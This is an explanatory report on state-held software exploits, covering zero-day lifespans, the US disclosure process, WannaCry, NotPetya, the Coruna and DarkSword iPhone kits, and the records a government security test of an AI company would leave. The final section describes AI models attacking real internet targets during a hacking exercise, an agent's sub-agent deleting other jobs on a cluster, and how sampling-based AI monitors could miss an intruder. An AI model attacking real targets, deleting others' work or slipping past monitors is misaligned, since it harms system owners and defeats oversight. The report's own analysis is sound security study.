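Owners know about these risks and try to break the links. The CIA's programmers removed a revealing file path from Fluxwire in version 3.5.0, the kind of clue that later helped expose fast16. Longhorn usually gave each target its own domain and internet address. Building completely separate tools for each operation would be safer still, but owners would lose the reuse that makes a toolkit affordable.

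New tools are expensive. Tierney, Wilson and colleagues estimated in *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* that keeping at least five working cyber weapons would cost the Marine Corps $125 million to $375 million over five years. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how long each vulnerability will last.

### How long zero-days last

RAND estimated the average life, 6.9 years, from 207 exploits that a private research group had developed. It treated the group as a stand-in for a state and checked which of the underlying flaws had become public.

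Some flaws were still secret when the study ended, so averaging only the lifespans of those that had become public would have given too low a figure. RAND instead used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. At each age, the method calculates what share of the remaining secret flaws stayed secret, then multiplies those shares together. If 10% become public in the first year and 10% of the remainder in the second, 81% stay secret through both years. Flaws that are still secret count for as long as the researchers could observe them.

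By this measure, a quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, and a quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

Ablon also reported how often outsiders found and disclosed flaws that the group was keeping secret. They disclosed a median of 0.87% of these flaws over 90 days and 5.7% over a year. Over the full 14 years, 40% became public.

The yearly rate looks too low for the average life. If 5.7% of flaws became public every year, the average flaw would last more than 17 years. Part of the gap is probably because the yearly rate is a median over the group's whole stock, which included old flaws that had already proved hard to find. The average life counts every flaw from the start, including those that became public quickly.

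### Why another study found higher rates

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found that 12.7% of more than 2,600 serious flaws had more than one discoverer. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. These figures come from the paper's October revision, which corrected an error in the July version. Some of the apparent rediscoveries in Chrome were duplicate reports from Google's own automatic testing system.

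The difference matters most for attacks that need several exploits. If an attack needs five and each has a 5.7% chance of becoming known within a year, the chance of losing at least one is about 25%. If each has a 12.7% chance, it is about 49%. Both results assume that the discoveries are independent.

The studies differ mainly because they asked different questions. RAND measured how often the public found flaws that a skilled team was hiding. Herr and colleagues measured how often a second person reported a flaw that somebody had already reported. Unlike RAND's data, theirs therefore leaves out flaws that nobody ever reported, which are probably the hardest to find and are the ones a state would most like to keep.

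More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Security researchers follow one another's work, so some may have been searching in the same place for the same reason. They would get no such hint about a flaw that was kept secret.

Herr and colleagues may also have missed many rediscoveries. They could count a second report only until a patch came out, and criminals who find a flaw rarely report it. RAND's sample was small and came from a single group that outsiders can't examine. RAND's rate is probably closer to what a state would experience, but the evidence is too limited for a precise estimate.

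Neither study measured how often a rival service finds the same flaw and keeps it secret. Clary (2017) notes in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* that RAND's figures also leave out theft. Neither study would have counted Buckeye's copying of an NSA exploit until someone made the flaw public.

Other estimates are shorter. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes an executive at the exploit seller Exodus who put the average shelf life at about one year. Tierney and colleagues estimated about three years for flaws in business IT systems and home network equipment. Their method makes the lives look shorter because it includes only flaws that someone had discovered and counts each flaw's life from the last major software update before its discovery.

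### How the United States decides which flaws to keep

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process began in 2010, but the government kept it secret until 2014. That year, Bloomberg reported that the NSA had long known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts web traffic. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied the report and revealed the process in its defence. But Michael Daniel, a former White House adviser, told Zetter for *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA reviewed the flaws it held, and did so internally.

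Under the original charter, an agency that finds a zero-day describes it to a secretariat and recommends whether to disclose it. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day, and they have five days to say how each choice would affect their work. If they disagree, a board votes. If the decision is to disclose, the agency has seven business days to do so. Otherwise the flaw stays secret and the board reviews the decision every year. If the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are using the flaw, the board has one business day to reconsider.

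A revised charter from 2017 puts the public interest and the security of critical systems first, unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. The board must therefore weigh the value of an operation against the danger to everyone who runs the software. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zetter that there is no reliable formula for doing this. Even Microsoft struggles to identify which medical devices or banking machines contain its code.

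The process has two large exceptions. Agencies don't have to submit flaws they buy under a non-disclosure agreement, or flaws a foreign government shares under a formal understanding. The first exception is especially awkward because a seller is most likely to demand such an agreement when it wants to sell the same flaw to other customers, so the flaws it exempts may be the ones other buyers are most likely to have.

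ODNI's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the first official count, reports that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. Twenty-nine were new to the process, and the board had previously decided to keep the other ten secret. ODNI doesn't know how many of the 39 now have patches, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

The count also leaves out how many flaws the government kept. Officials had said earlier that they disclosed more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed. If they disclosed exactly 90% of new submissions in 2023, the 29 new disclosures would imply about 32 submissions and three flaws kept. At that rate, the ten older flaws released that year would have taken about three years to accumulate. That is possible, but the government may also have been keeping more than 10%.

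### What AI changes

These lifetimes describe software from before AI could search it for flaws on a large scale. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws, and which kinds they find. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures doubled in 2026. Half of the flaws AI discovered let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, as EternalBlue did.

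In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because of its hacking ability. Only selected organisations could use it, to secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

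Faster exploitation makes a flaw more dangerous once it is known, but a government's secret stockpile shrinks only when someone else finds the flaws in it. The surge in disclosures suggests that this is happening more often, though many of the new finds may be in software that no agency was attacking. If AI doubled RAND's yearly rediscovery rate to 11.4%, an attack that needs five exploits would have about a 45% chance of losing at least one within a year, up from 25%. Agencies can also use AI to find replacements, so they may depend less on keeping any one flaw for years.

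AI can also speed up the analysis of a captured tool. 404 Media reported that by October 2026 hobbyists were using it to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, which had previously taken volunteers years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that the task suits AI because a computer can check the result against the original. Malware analysts could use the same check, but they would still need the key to read encrypted modules like GrayFish's.

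The government's review process may struggle with the extra flaws. In *After the Flood* (2026), Daniel argues that the process needs to change because of AI. A board that consults several agencies on each flaw and reviews every retained one annually could manage dozens more easily than thousands.

The government has also announced Gold Eagle, an AI-powered programme to coordinate work on vulnerabilities. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called its promises overblown but thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

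## How leaked tools were reused in WannaCry, NotPetya and iPhone attacks

In 2017 two worms spread around the world using exploits the Shadow Brokers had released in April. WannaCry struck on 12 May, 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaws and 28 days after the release. NotPetya followed on 27 June, 105 days after the patch and 74 days after the release. In 2025 Google tracked an iPhone hacking kit called Coruna, which may be partly American, as it passed from spies to criminals.

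### Why EternalBlue suited a worm

EternalBlue could take over a Windows computer without the victim doing anything. Many exploits work only if the victim acts, for example by opening a document, and even Stuxnet's shortcut exploit needed someone to open the folder on a USB stick. EternalBlue attacked the Windows file-sharing service, which runs in the background on most Windows computers and accepts messages from other machines. It sent messages that the service handled wrongly, which let it take control before anyone had logged in. Because the service was part of the core of Windows, the attackers' code ran with the highest permissions and needed no second exploit.

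Companies can't easily switch off file sharing because people in the office need it to reach shared folders. A firewall can block file-sharing messages from the internet, but messages between office computers still have to get through, so one infected laptop could attack nearly every computer around it.

Suppose each infected computer infects one more every ten minutes. The number of infections would double 17 times in less than three hours, from one to more than 130,000. The ten-minute interval is invented, and real outbreaks slow down as they run out of vulnerable machines, but no team of human operators could keep up with a worm that spreads this way.

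WannaCry used EternalBlue to break into a machine, then used DoublePulsar, a small Equation Group implant, to load the worm onto it. DoublePulsar stayed in memory, so a restart removed it. It did not authenticate commands, so one hacker could use a copy that another had installed. In late April 2017, Dan Goodin reported in Ars Technica that scans had found DoublePulsar on more than 55,000 machines. WannaCry looked for machines that already had the implant and used the existing copy.

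The NSA required a supervisor to approve each target, but that rule applied only inside the agency, and the exploit worked just as well without approval.

### WannaCry and its kill switch

WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a computer's files and demands payment to unlock them. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, which checks public spending for the British Parliament.

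On the evening of 12 May, a security researcher named Marcus Hutchins accidentally stopped most of the damage. WannaCry's code contained a web address that nobody had registered, and Hutchins registered it to count the infected machines, much as Kaspersky had done with its sinkholes. Each copy of the worm tried to contact that address before encrypting anything, and stopped if it got an answer. This did not unlock computers that WannaCry had already encrypted. The programmers may have added the check to keep the worm from running on analysts' test systems, which often answer every web request.

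Within two weeks Symantec had linked the worm to Lazarus, the North Korean hacking group. Its best evidence came from earlier versions of WannaCry, which had hit a few organisations between February and April. On the first victim's network, Symantec found three other pieces of malware that it tied to Lazarus. The US government publicly blamed North Korea in December 2017. In September 2018 the Justice Department charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, but he has never stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence. North Korea denies involvement.

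### The damage to England's health service

WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. It locked computers at 34 of them. The other 46 reported no infections, but many had shut down email and other systems as a precaution because nobody had told them early enough what to do. The worm also locked computers at 595 family doctors' practices.

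Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. At least 139 people with urgent referrals for possible cancer had their appointments cancelled. The often-quoted total of 19,494 cancelled appointments is an estimate. NHS England counted 6,912 and scaled up using the normal ratio of follow-up to first appointments. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients, and none paid the ransom.

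Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which Microsoft had issued a patch in March. NHS Digital, which handled national IT, had asked trusts on 17 March and again on 28 April to install it. But nobody checked whether they had, and NHS Digital couldn't force them to. It had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. By the evening of 14 May, two days after the attack, only 44% of family doctors' practices had installed the necessary patches.

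About 5% of NHS equipment still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported. Some of these machines were scanners with XP built in, which hospitals couldn't update themselves. Hospitals could have disconnected the scanners from the rest of the network, but staff would then have had to carry results around by hand. The National Audit Office also found that better management of internet-facing firewalls would have protected organisations whether or not they had patched their systems.

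### NotPetya and the accounting program

NotPetya entered through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes. Attackers had taken over the program's update server, and on 27 June 2017 they used it to deliver the worm. Anton Cherepanov of the security company ESET found that they had hidden a backdoor in at least three earlier updates. The first of these came out on 14 April, the day the Shadow Brokers released the Windows exploits.

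Once inside a company, NotPetya spread to other computers in two ways. It used EternalBlue and a related exploit, EternalRomance, to infect unpatched machines. It also collected passwords that Windows had kept in memory after people logged in, then used them with Windows' own administration tools. Even a fully patched computer would accept these logins because they looked like an administrator's.

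NotPetya was a tool for destroying data, although it displayed a ransom demand. Paying was pointless because the identification number it gave each victim was random, so the attackers could not have used it to work out a decryption key. NotPetya spread through the internal networks of foreign companies with offices in Ukraine, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck.

In February 2018 the British and American governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. In October 2020 a US grand jury charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over that attack and others, including those on Ukraine's power grid. Russia denies responsibility, and none of the six has stood trial.

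The usual estimate of NotPetya's damage, about $10 billion, comes from a White House assessment. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, confirmed it to Andy Greenberg of WIRED in 2018. Greenberg also listed losses at six companies totaling about $2.3 billion, from $870 million at Merck down to $129 million at the consumer goods maker Reckitt Benckiser. The remaining three-quarters would have to come from all the other victims, including most of those in Ukraine. That is plausible, but without a published method the figure is a rough guess.

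### How much of the harm did the leak cause?

Symantec found that earlier versions of WannaCry were almost identical to the May version except that they spread with stolen passwords instead of EternalBlue, the leaked exploit, which makes them an unusually good comparison. One of them infected more than 100 computers in a single organisation within two minutes, but Symantec knew of only a handful of organisations that the earlier versions had reached. The May version reached 200,000 computers. Its makers may also have tried harder to spread it, but a worm that depended on passwords from one organisation could hardly have jumped to thousands of unconnected ones.

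But the patch would have stopped WannaCry too. All the NHS organisations it infected had unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. The leak and the missing patches were each necessary for most of the damage, so it makes little sense to assign a percentage to each.

The role of the leaked exploits in NotPetya is harder to judge because the malware also reached patched machines, but a simple example suggests they could have added a lot. Suppose a company has 1,000 computers, 50 of them unpatched, and 5% of all the computers hold in memory an administrator's password that opens the whole network. If NotPetya starts on one patched accounting computer and can use only stolen passwords, it has a 5% chance of taking over the network. If it can also use the leaked exploits to search the 50 unpatched machines for a password, its chance rises to about 93%.

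These figures are invented, and they assume that passwords are scattered at random, which they rarely are. For example, accounting computers at some companies may well have already held administrators' passwords. The example still shows why a company that had patched 95% of its computers could lose nearly all of them, and why the two methods did more harm together than either would have alone.

The attackers' motive and way in did not come from the leak. They had their first backdoor in M.E.Doc by the day of the dump, and the same GRU officers have been accused of cutting off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, before the exploits were public. Ukraine would probably have suffered a destructive attack without the leak. The leaked exploits most likely made the attack spread further inside each network, so more of the damage fell on companies outside Ukraine.

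Without the dump, somebody might have worked out a similar exploit from Microsoft's patch. Buckeye had shown a year earlier that a skilled group could rebuild a related exploit without the originals. But the dump let attackers skip most of that work, which takes skill and would have taken weeks. More people would have installed the patch in that time.

### Microsoft and the NSA's defenders

Two days after WannaCry struck, Microsoft's Brad Smith accused governments of stockpiling flaws and renewed a proposal from that February for a "Digital Geneva Convention", which would require governments to report flaws to software makers instead of keeping, selling or exploiting them. He also put some responsibility on customers, since so many computers were still vulnerable two months after the patch, but acknowledged that updating a large organisation's systems can be difficult.

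The NSA's defenders answered that criminals had built and released the worm. At a White House briefing on 15 May, Bossert said that the NSA had not developed a tool for holding data to ransom. In August, Rick Ledgett, the agency's recently retired deputy director, argued on the website Lawfare against disclosing every flaw. He pointed out that both worms had exploited software for which a fix or a newer version existed. He argued that with full disclosure the United States would lose valuable intelligence while its rivals kept using flaws of their own.

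British auditors, who had no reason to defend the NSA, also stressed the patch. In a statement on the ICO's *NHS cyber attack* page, Amyas Morse, who headed the National Audit Office, called WannaCry "relatively unsophisticated" and said that basic security could have prevented it. The Scientific American essay *WannaCry Report Shows NHS Chiefs Knew of Security Danger* blamed senior managers for failing to act on a danger they knew about. The auditors found no clear relationship between whether a trust was infected and how inspectors had rated its leadership. That doesn't refute the essay, because those inspections had not focused on cybersecurity and the essay was also about the leaders of the whole service.

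The patch Ledgett pointed to probably existed only because the theft had forced the NSA to warn Microsoft. If the NSA had reported the flaw when it first used EternalBlue, Microsoft would still have been supporting Windows XP and could have released Windows 8.1 and Windows 10 without the flaw. People who never install updates would then have been safe once they bought a new computer.

Microsoft had an interest in drawing attention to governments' role, because it had written the flawed code and released a general patch for Windows XP only after WannaCry struck. Still, the episode makes a strong case against keeping flaws like this one secret for years, especially when the agency knows how dangerous they are. It doesn't show that governments should report every flaw they find, since most can't spread a worm around the world within hours.

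### Coruna's three users

The iPhone attacks of 2025 took longer to unfold, and nobody published the tools at the start. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw Coruna in three different sets of hands within a year:

| Seen by Google | User | Targets | What Google recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A customer of a surveillance vendor | Selected individuals | Parts of one exploit chain |
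| Summer 2025 | UNC6353, a suspected Russian spying group | Visitors to hacked Ukrainian websites | Several browser exploits |
| End of 2025 | UNC6691, criminals working from China | Visitors to fake finance and cryptocurrency websites | The complete kit |

In each case, opening a web page was enough to trigger the attack. Code on the page identified the iPhone model and its version of iOS, Apple's operating system, then chose a matching exploit. A single attack used only a few exploits, but Coruna needed 23, arranged in five chains, to cover every version from iOS 13, released in 2019, to iOS 17.2.1, released in December 2023. It stopped if the phone was in Lockdown Mode, an Apple setting that turns off features attackers often abuse.

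Each of the three users was less selective than the one before. The suspected Russian group hid the kit on many Ukrainian sites, including shops and local services, but sent the exploits only to certain iPhone users in one area. The criminals attacked anyone with a vulnerable iPhone, anywhere. This broad use also exposed their tools. One of their sites served a debug version that left the exploits and the programmers' code names readable, which is how Google learned the name Coruna. Only pieces of the kit had been exposed earlier, when a spy used it sparingly.

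The criminals had also changed what the kit delivered. Google found an implant that searched photos and notes for bank details and the recovery phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets, where it had expected something like a surveillance vendor's spyware. The implant's log messages were in Chinese, and some comments looked as if an AI model had written them. The exploits came with detailed notes in native English, so someone had evidently added a new, cheaply made implant to an older set of expensive exploits.

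Google described this as a sign of an active market for "second hand" zero-day exploits, though it could not say how the kit had passed from one user to the next. By then the exploits were no longer zero-days in the usual sense. Apple had patched the flaw behind the newest browser exploit on 22 January 2024, more than a year before Google captured it in use. Phones with current software were safe, just as updates would have protected most computers from WannaCry.

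### Did Trenchant build Coruna?

Google did not name Coruna's developer. TechCrunch, citing two anonymous sources, reported that Trenchant built at least part of the kit. Schneier described that report as saying Coruna was "definitely of US origin", which is more than the two sources can establish.

SecurityWeek reported in *Nation-State iOS Exploit Kit ‘Coruna’ Found Powering Global Attacks* that the mobile security company iVerify had also found the kit, independently of Google. iVerify co-founder Rocky Cole told WIRED that the kit had cost millions of dollars to develop and resembled modules that others had publicly attributed to the US government. He called it the first known case of "very likely" American tools reaching both rival states and criminals in this way. Equation Group exploits had reached both by 2017, so Cole presumably meant iPhone tools.

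Coruna is also connected to Operation Triangulation, the campaign that infected the iPhones of Kaspersky staff. Both attacks exploited two of the same flaws, but this proves little because details of the flaws were public and other researchers had written their own exploits. Some links in Google's report still worked, so Kaspersky downloaded and decrypted the whole kit and compared the code. It found that one of Coruna's five exploits for the iPhone's kernel, the core of the operating system, was an updated version of the one used against its staff.

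Kaspersky says it is confident that the kernel exploits in Triangulation and Coruna had the same author. Two of the five date from after Kaspersky exposed Triangulation in 2023, so the developers kept extending their framework. This is good evidence of a shared developer, but not of the developer's nationality. The public claim that the NSA was behind Triangulation comes from Russia's security service, which offered no proof. The link to Triangulation therefore doesn't show that Coruna is American without other evidence that Triangulation was.

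If Trenchant built Coruna, Peter Williams's sales to a Russian broker are an obvious way it could have leaked. The dates allow this, and the first group Google saw using it after the surveillance vendor's customer was a suspected Russian one. But it isn't public whether any of the eight components he sold attacked iPhones, or whether one component could contain several exploits. Surveillance vendors also buy exploits from many suppliers, and Google saw the vendor's customer using Coruna before it saw the suspected Russian group do so. That order counts only slightly against the theory, because the groups may have got the kit in a different order.

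The kit probably came from a company or agency in the United States or a close ally, but it is less certain that Williams sold it.

### DarkSword and the spread to criminals

A second iPhone kit spread in a similar way. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes DarkSword, which chained six vulnerabilities and worked on iOS 18.4 to 18.7. From November 2025, Google saw it used in attacks on people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Malaysia. Customers of the Turkish surveillance vendor PARS Defense carried out some of these attacks. By December, the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna was also using DarkSword in Ukraine.

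The groups using DarkSword differed in how well they understood it. One group's code for choosing an exploit did not account for iOS 18.7, which had been out for two months, so Google suspected that somebody had written that part months before the group got it. PARS Defense's version selected the right exploits and encrypted them on their way to the phone. These differences suggest that several buyers each adapted a kit written by someone else. No comparable evidence ties DarkSword to a Western government, so the trade in second-hand exploits doesn't depend on leaks from American contractors.

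Unlike Coruna, DarkSword was then posted publicly, as the Shadow Brokers' tools had been. According to *An Instagram ad was all it took* (Pogorelec, 2026), Google and two partners described it in March 2026, and within a week a newer version appeared on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The whole kit is written in JavaScript, the language of web pages, so anyone can read and edit it without first decoding machine instructions.

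By the autumn, criminals were using both Coruna and DarkSword on a large scale. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) traced one operation that had used more than 480 advertising domains since May and targeted people in over 47 countries. Its operators bought ads, and anyone who tapped one on a vulnerable iPhone landed on a page that attacked the phone. The operators accidentally left their source code exposed on one of their servers. The code picked a kit to suit each phone and credited every stolen wallet to the ad campaign that brought in the victim. It also named two other kits, for phones that neither Coruna nor DarkSword could attack, but parts of those two kits were missing, so it isn't clear how well they worked.

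A separate operation, DeadTag, bought expired domains from which shopping websites were still loading code. It sold the websites' visitor traffic to other criminals, some of whom attacked the visitors' iPhones. Pogorelec reports that the affected websites had an estimated 135 million visits a month in total. That figure is a poor measure of the damage, since most visitors would not have had a vulnerable iPhone and the researchers didn't report how many phones the criminals infected.

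Other measures are only slightly more reliable. iVerify found signs of spyware in nearly one in 900 scans by ordinary iPhone users, but people who suspect something is wrong are more likely to scan their phones. AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (2026) reports a security company's finding that most of the attacks it detected were criminal. Governments previously used this kind of tool mostly against journalists, officials and other chosen targets.

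On 30 November 2026 WhatsApp announced that everyone with a vulnerable version of iOS would have to update within weeks to keep using the app. Telegram had warned its users a few days earlier. Neither company named the malware, but according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026), Coruna, DarkSword or similar kits were the likely cause. WhatsApp can lock people out until they update, a power NHS Digital lacked when it asked hospitals to install a patch in 2017.

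## What a government test would leave in an AI company's systems and records

Unlike the victims of WannaCry, NotPetya and Coruna, an AI company that took part in a government test would agree in advance to be attacked. Even if it promised to delete the records the attack left, other firms would hold some of them, and a court could demand many of the rest.

### Testing a company and testing a model

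A *government test* is an authorised attack by a government team on an AI company's systems, to learn whether a state could steal its model weights. It measures the company's security, not the capabilities of its models.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute already run a different kind of government test, which examines what a model can do, such as whether it can break into computers. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reported in May 2026 that CAISI had finished more than 40 of these evaluations before the models' release. The NSA contributes experts to a related taskforce, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

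People call both kinds of test "red-teaming", which makes official documents hard to interpret. In the competition described in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, for instance, people attacked AI agents, not the networks of the companies that built them.

The two kinds of test also leave their evidence in different places. In July 2026 the British institute ran one hacking exercise 122 times on several models, and in ten runs a model attacked real targets on the internet. When Anthropic published its risk report more than two weeks later, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts, according to a summary of the report, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The institute had the transcripts, and Anthropic was waiting for them. In a government test, most of the evidence would be on the company's own machines, which would worry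 the government.

### No such test is publicly known

There is no public record of a state unit attacking an AI company's live systems with the company's agreement. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because both sides would have good reasons to keep such a test secret.

The closest thing to a public mandate is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). On 5 June President Trump gave the NSA and several other agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include "joint AI red-team exercises", help with vetting staff and better security for data centres. The exercises could target models, companies or both. The passage is about protecting the technology, so it is natural to read it as including attacks on companies, but the memorandum never mentions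 stealing weights. A classified annex was due within 90 days and may be more specific.

The NSA has described its work with AI companies in milder terms, with an official telling The Washington Times (2024) that the agency would share what it knew about foreign hackers. The NSA now runs this work through its Super Intelligence Security Center, which it says uses intelligence to guide its work with industry.

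The better-known executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, came three days before the memorandum and concerns AI models. It set up a classified process for measuring the models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. The government must protect that access with rules on confidentiality and insider risk. The order doesn't provide for attacks on a developer's network.

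Much of the programme is secret. Companies can't opt out of the NSA's measurements and may never learn the results (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. In *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models" but didn't name the participating companies. On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines, and sometimes slows, unreleased models more than the public knew. So the government could easily test a company's defences without announcing it.

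The companies' current security is also a reason to want a government test. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people told the *Financial Times* that both companies were at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting model weights. Level 3 should keep out criminals but not a capable state. Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessment without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair complaint about the method, but Anthropic said in its own August report that its protections are not meant to stop state attackers with new chains of zero-days. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, wants the government to give them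 classified threat assessments and specialist help.

### One exploit and one implant

Suppose the government team uses one exploit to take over an engineer's laptop, installs one implant there, and then uses the engineer's account to reach the cloud storage that holds the weights.

The laptop probably runs endpoint security software, which may send its vendor a copy of the implant, as happened with the archive on Nghia Hoang Pho's computer. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint keeps data for 180 days, according to Microsoft's documentation. The company can ask a vendor to delete data sooner, but it can't check whether an analyst has already saved a sample or turned it into a detection rule for every other customer.

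The company's own controls create more records. Anthropic's report lists ten that protect its weights. One allows only approved programs to run and would normally log any attempt to run another. Another requires two people to approve access to the weights, so a colleague would see any request and might ask about it. A third limits how much data can leave the network, which matters because weights are very large files. Central monitoring copies records of such events off the machine where they happened. Anthropic redacted caveats about six of the ten controls, so outsiders can't tell how complete these records would be.

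Cloud providers keep a log of administrative actions, such as changes to an account's permissions. Amazon's standard log goes back 90 days and Google's 400, and customers can't delete or edit either. These logs would expose what the team did with the engineer's account, but they wouldn't contain the exploit or the implant.

Network recordings can contain the tools themselves, if the company can decrypt the traffic. Few companies keep full recordings for long because the files are so large. A connection carrying ten gigabits a second produces about 108 terabytes a day. Companies more often keep summaries of which machines connected and when, and these can still reveal a command-and-control server.

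An image of the laptop's memory is the most revealing record, since it can contain the implant in decrypted form. Somebody would make one only after becoming suspicious, and the image would then belong to whoever made it, perhaps an outside investigator.

Backups are easy to forget, and one that runs while the implant is on the disk will preserve it. Many companies lock their backups until a set date to protect against ransomware, and some locks stop even the account owner from deleting a backup before then.

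| Record | Who holds it | For how long | Can the company delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint security data | Security vendor | 180 days at Microsoft; samples possibly longer | Only by asking the vendor |
| Cloud activity logs | Cloud provider | 90 days at Amazon, 400 at Google | No |
| Network recordings | Company | Company decides; often days for full traffic | Yes |
| Memory images | Company or hired investigators | Until someone deletes them | Only its own copies |
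| Backups | Company or cloud provider | Company decides; often months | Not while locked |
| Alerts, tickets and staff messages | Company and its software suppliers | Company decides; often years | Mostly |

The periods for Microsoft, Amazon and Google apply to their standard services, and a large AI company may have negotiated different ones. It may also use several cloud providers. Anthropic says in its report that protecting weights is getting harder, partly because new computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies.

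The government could ask the company to erase everything afterwards, but someone would first have to list the implant's file names, hashes and server addresses. That list would be another sensitive document, because a rival service could use it to search its own networks for the implant, and everyone doing the clean-up would need to read it.

### Alerts that people and AI monitors read

A realistic test needs defenders who don't know about it, so only a few executives would be told, and everyone else would treat an alert as a real attack. Good security practice could lead them to copy the laptop's memory, call in an investigator, or upload the implant to VirusTotal, as somebody in Belgium did with part of Regin.

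AI companies also use AI models to monitor their systems. Anthropic's monitors mostly check what its own AI agents do, so they would detect the government team only if its attack passed through one of those agents. In the August report, the share of records checked ranged from all of them for some coding agents to one in 5,000 for miscellaneous traffic. One large category was sampled at 0.2%. If an intruder's activity produced 100 records in that category and each was sampled independently, the monitor would have about an 18% chance of checking at least one. After a second filter, staff review about 50 cases a week.

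Some events leave no record. An Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent a task on a sensitive computing cluster, and one of its sub-agents deleted many other jobs. The company noticed because the jobs were gone, but it couldn't confirm what the agent had been trying to do.

In early 2026, a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking this monitoring with Anthropic's permission and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic had fixed some of them by August and kept descriptions of others out of the public report. This is only a partial precedent for a government test, because it was done by one private researcher and tested how well the company watches its own AI. But it shows that an AI company will let outsiders look for such weaknesses and publish part of the result.

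A copy can also end up with an AI provider, because an analyst who finds a strange file may well paste its code into a chatbot and ask what it does. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. If the analyst works for an outside security vendor that uses another company's model, the code may reach a firm that doesn't know about the test.

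### Staff without clearances

In the United States, only citizens can normally get a security clearance, and a company needs government approval before it can store classified material. Most AI company employees have no clearance, and many are foreign nationals. If an exploit were classified, leaving it on an ordinary laptop would itself break the rules.

Agencies may avoid this problem by not classifying the code that reaches the target. WikiLeaks claimed in 2017 that the CIA left most of its hacking tools unclassified because its officers could otherwise have got into trouble for putting classified information on the internet, though this was WikiLeaks' own interpretation of the files. If it is right, an employee who kept a copy of the implant might not be breaking the laws on classified information, and the agency would have to rely on a contract instead.

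A contract works best when it covers few people, but AI companies tend to share security information widely among their staff. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, all full-time employees can read the unredacted version, which includes details of the company's protections that it hides from attackers. That openness probably helps staff protect the company, but the results of a government test would need to be shared with far fewer people.

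Excluding foreign nationals would be harder still. Regan mentions in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months* that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' use of its most advanced models. To apply a similar rule to a test, a company would have to find out who can open each log, including people at its suppliers.

Contractors add to the uncertainty. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few workers at data-labelling vendors had obtained a key to models they weren't supposed to use, including Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* stresses that they didn't reach the weights or the company's core networks. Most records of a government test would be on those networks, so the case suggests that a company can misjudge who has access but is weaker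 evidence that contractors could read its security logs.

Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that AI companies are recruiting from US intelligence agencies to defend themselves against foreign spies. These recruits are more likely than other employees to hold clearances, which would make them natural contacts for a test. But they are also the employees most likely to recognise a former employer's tool.

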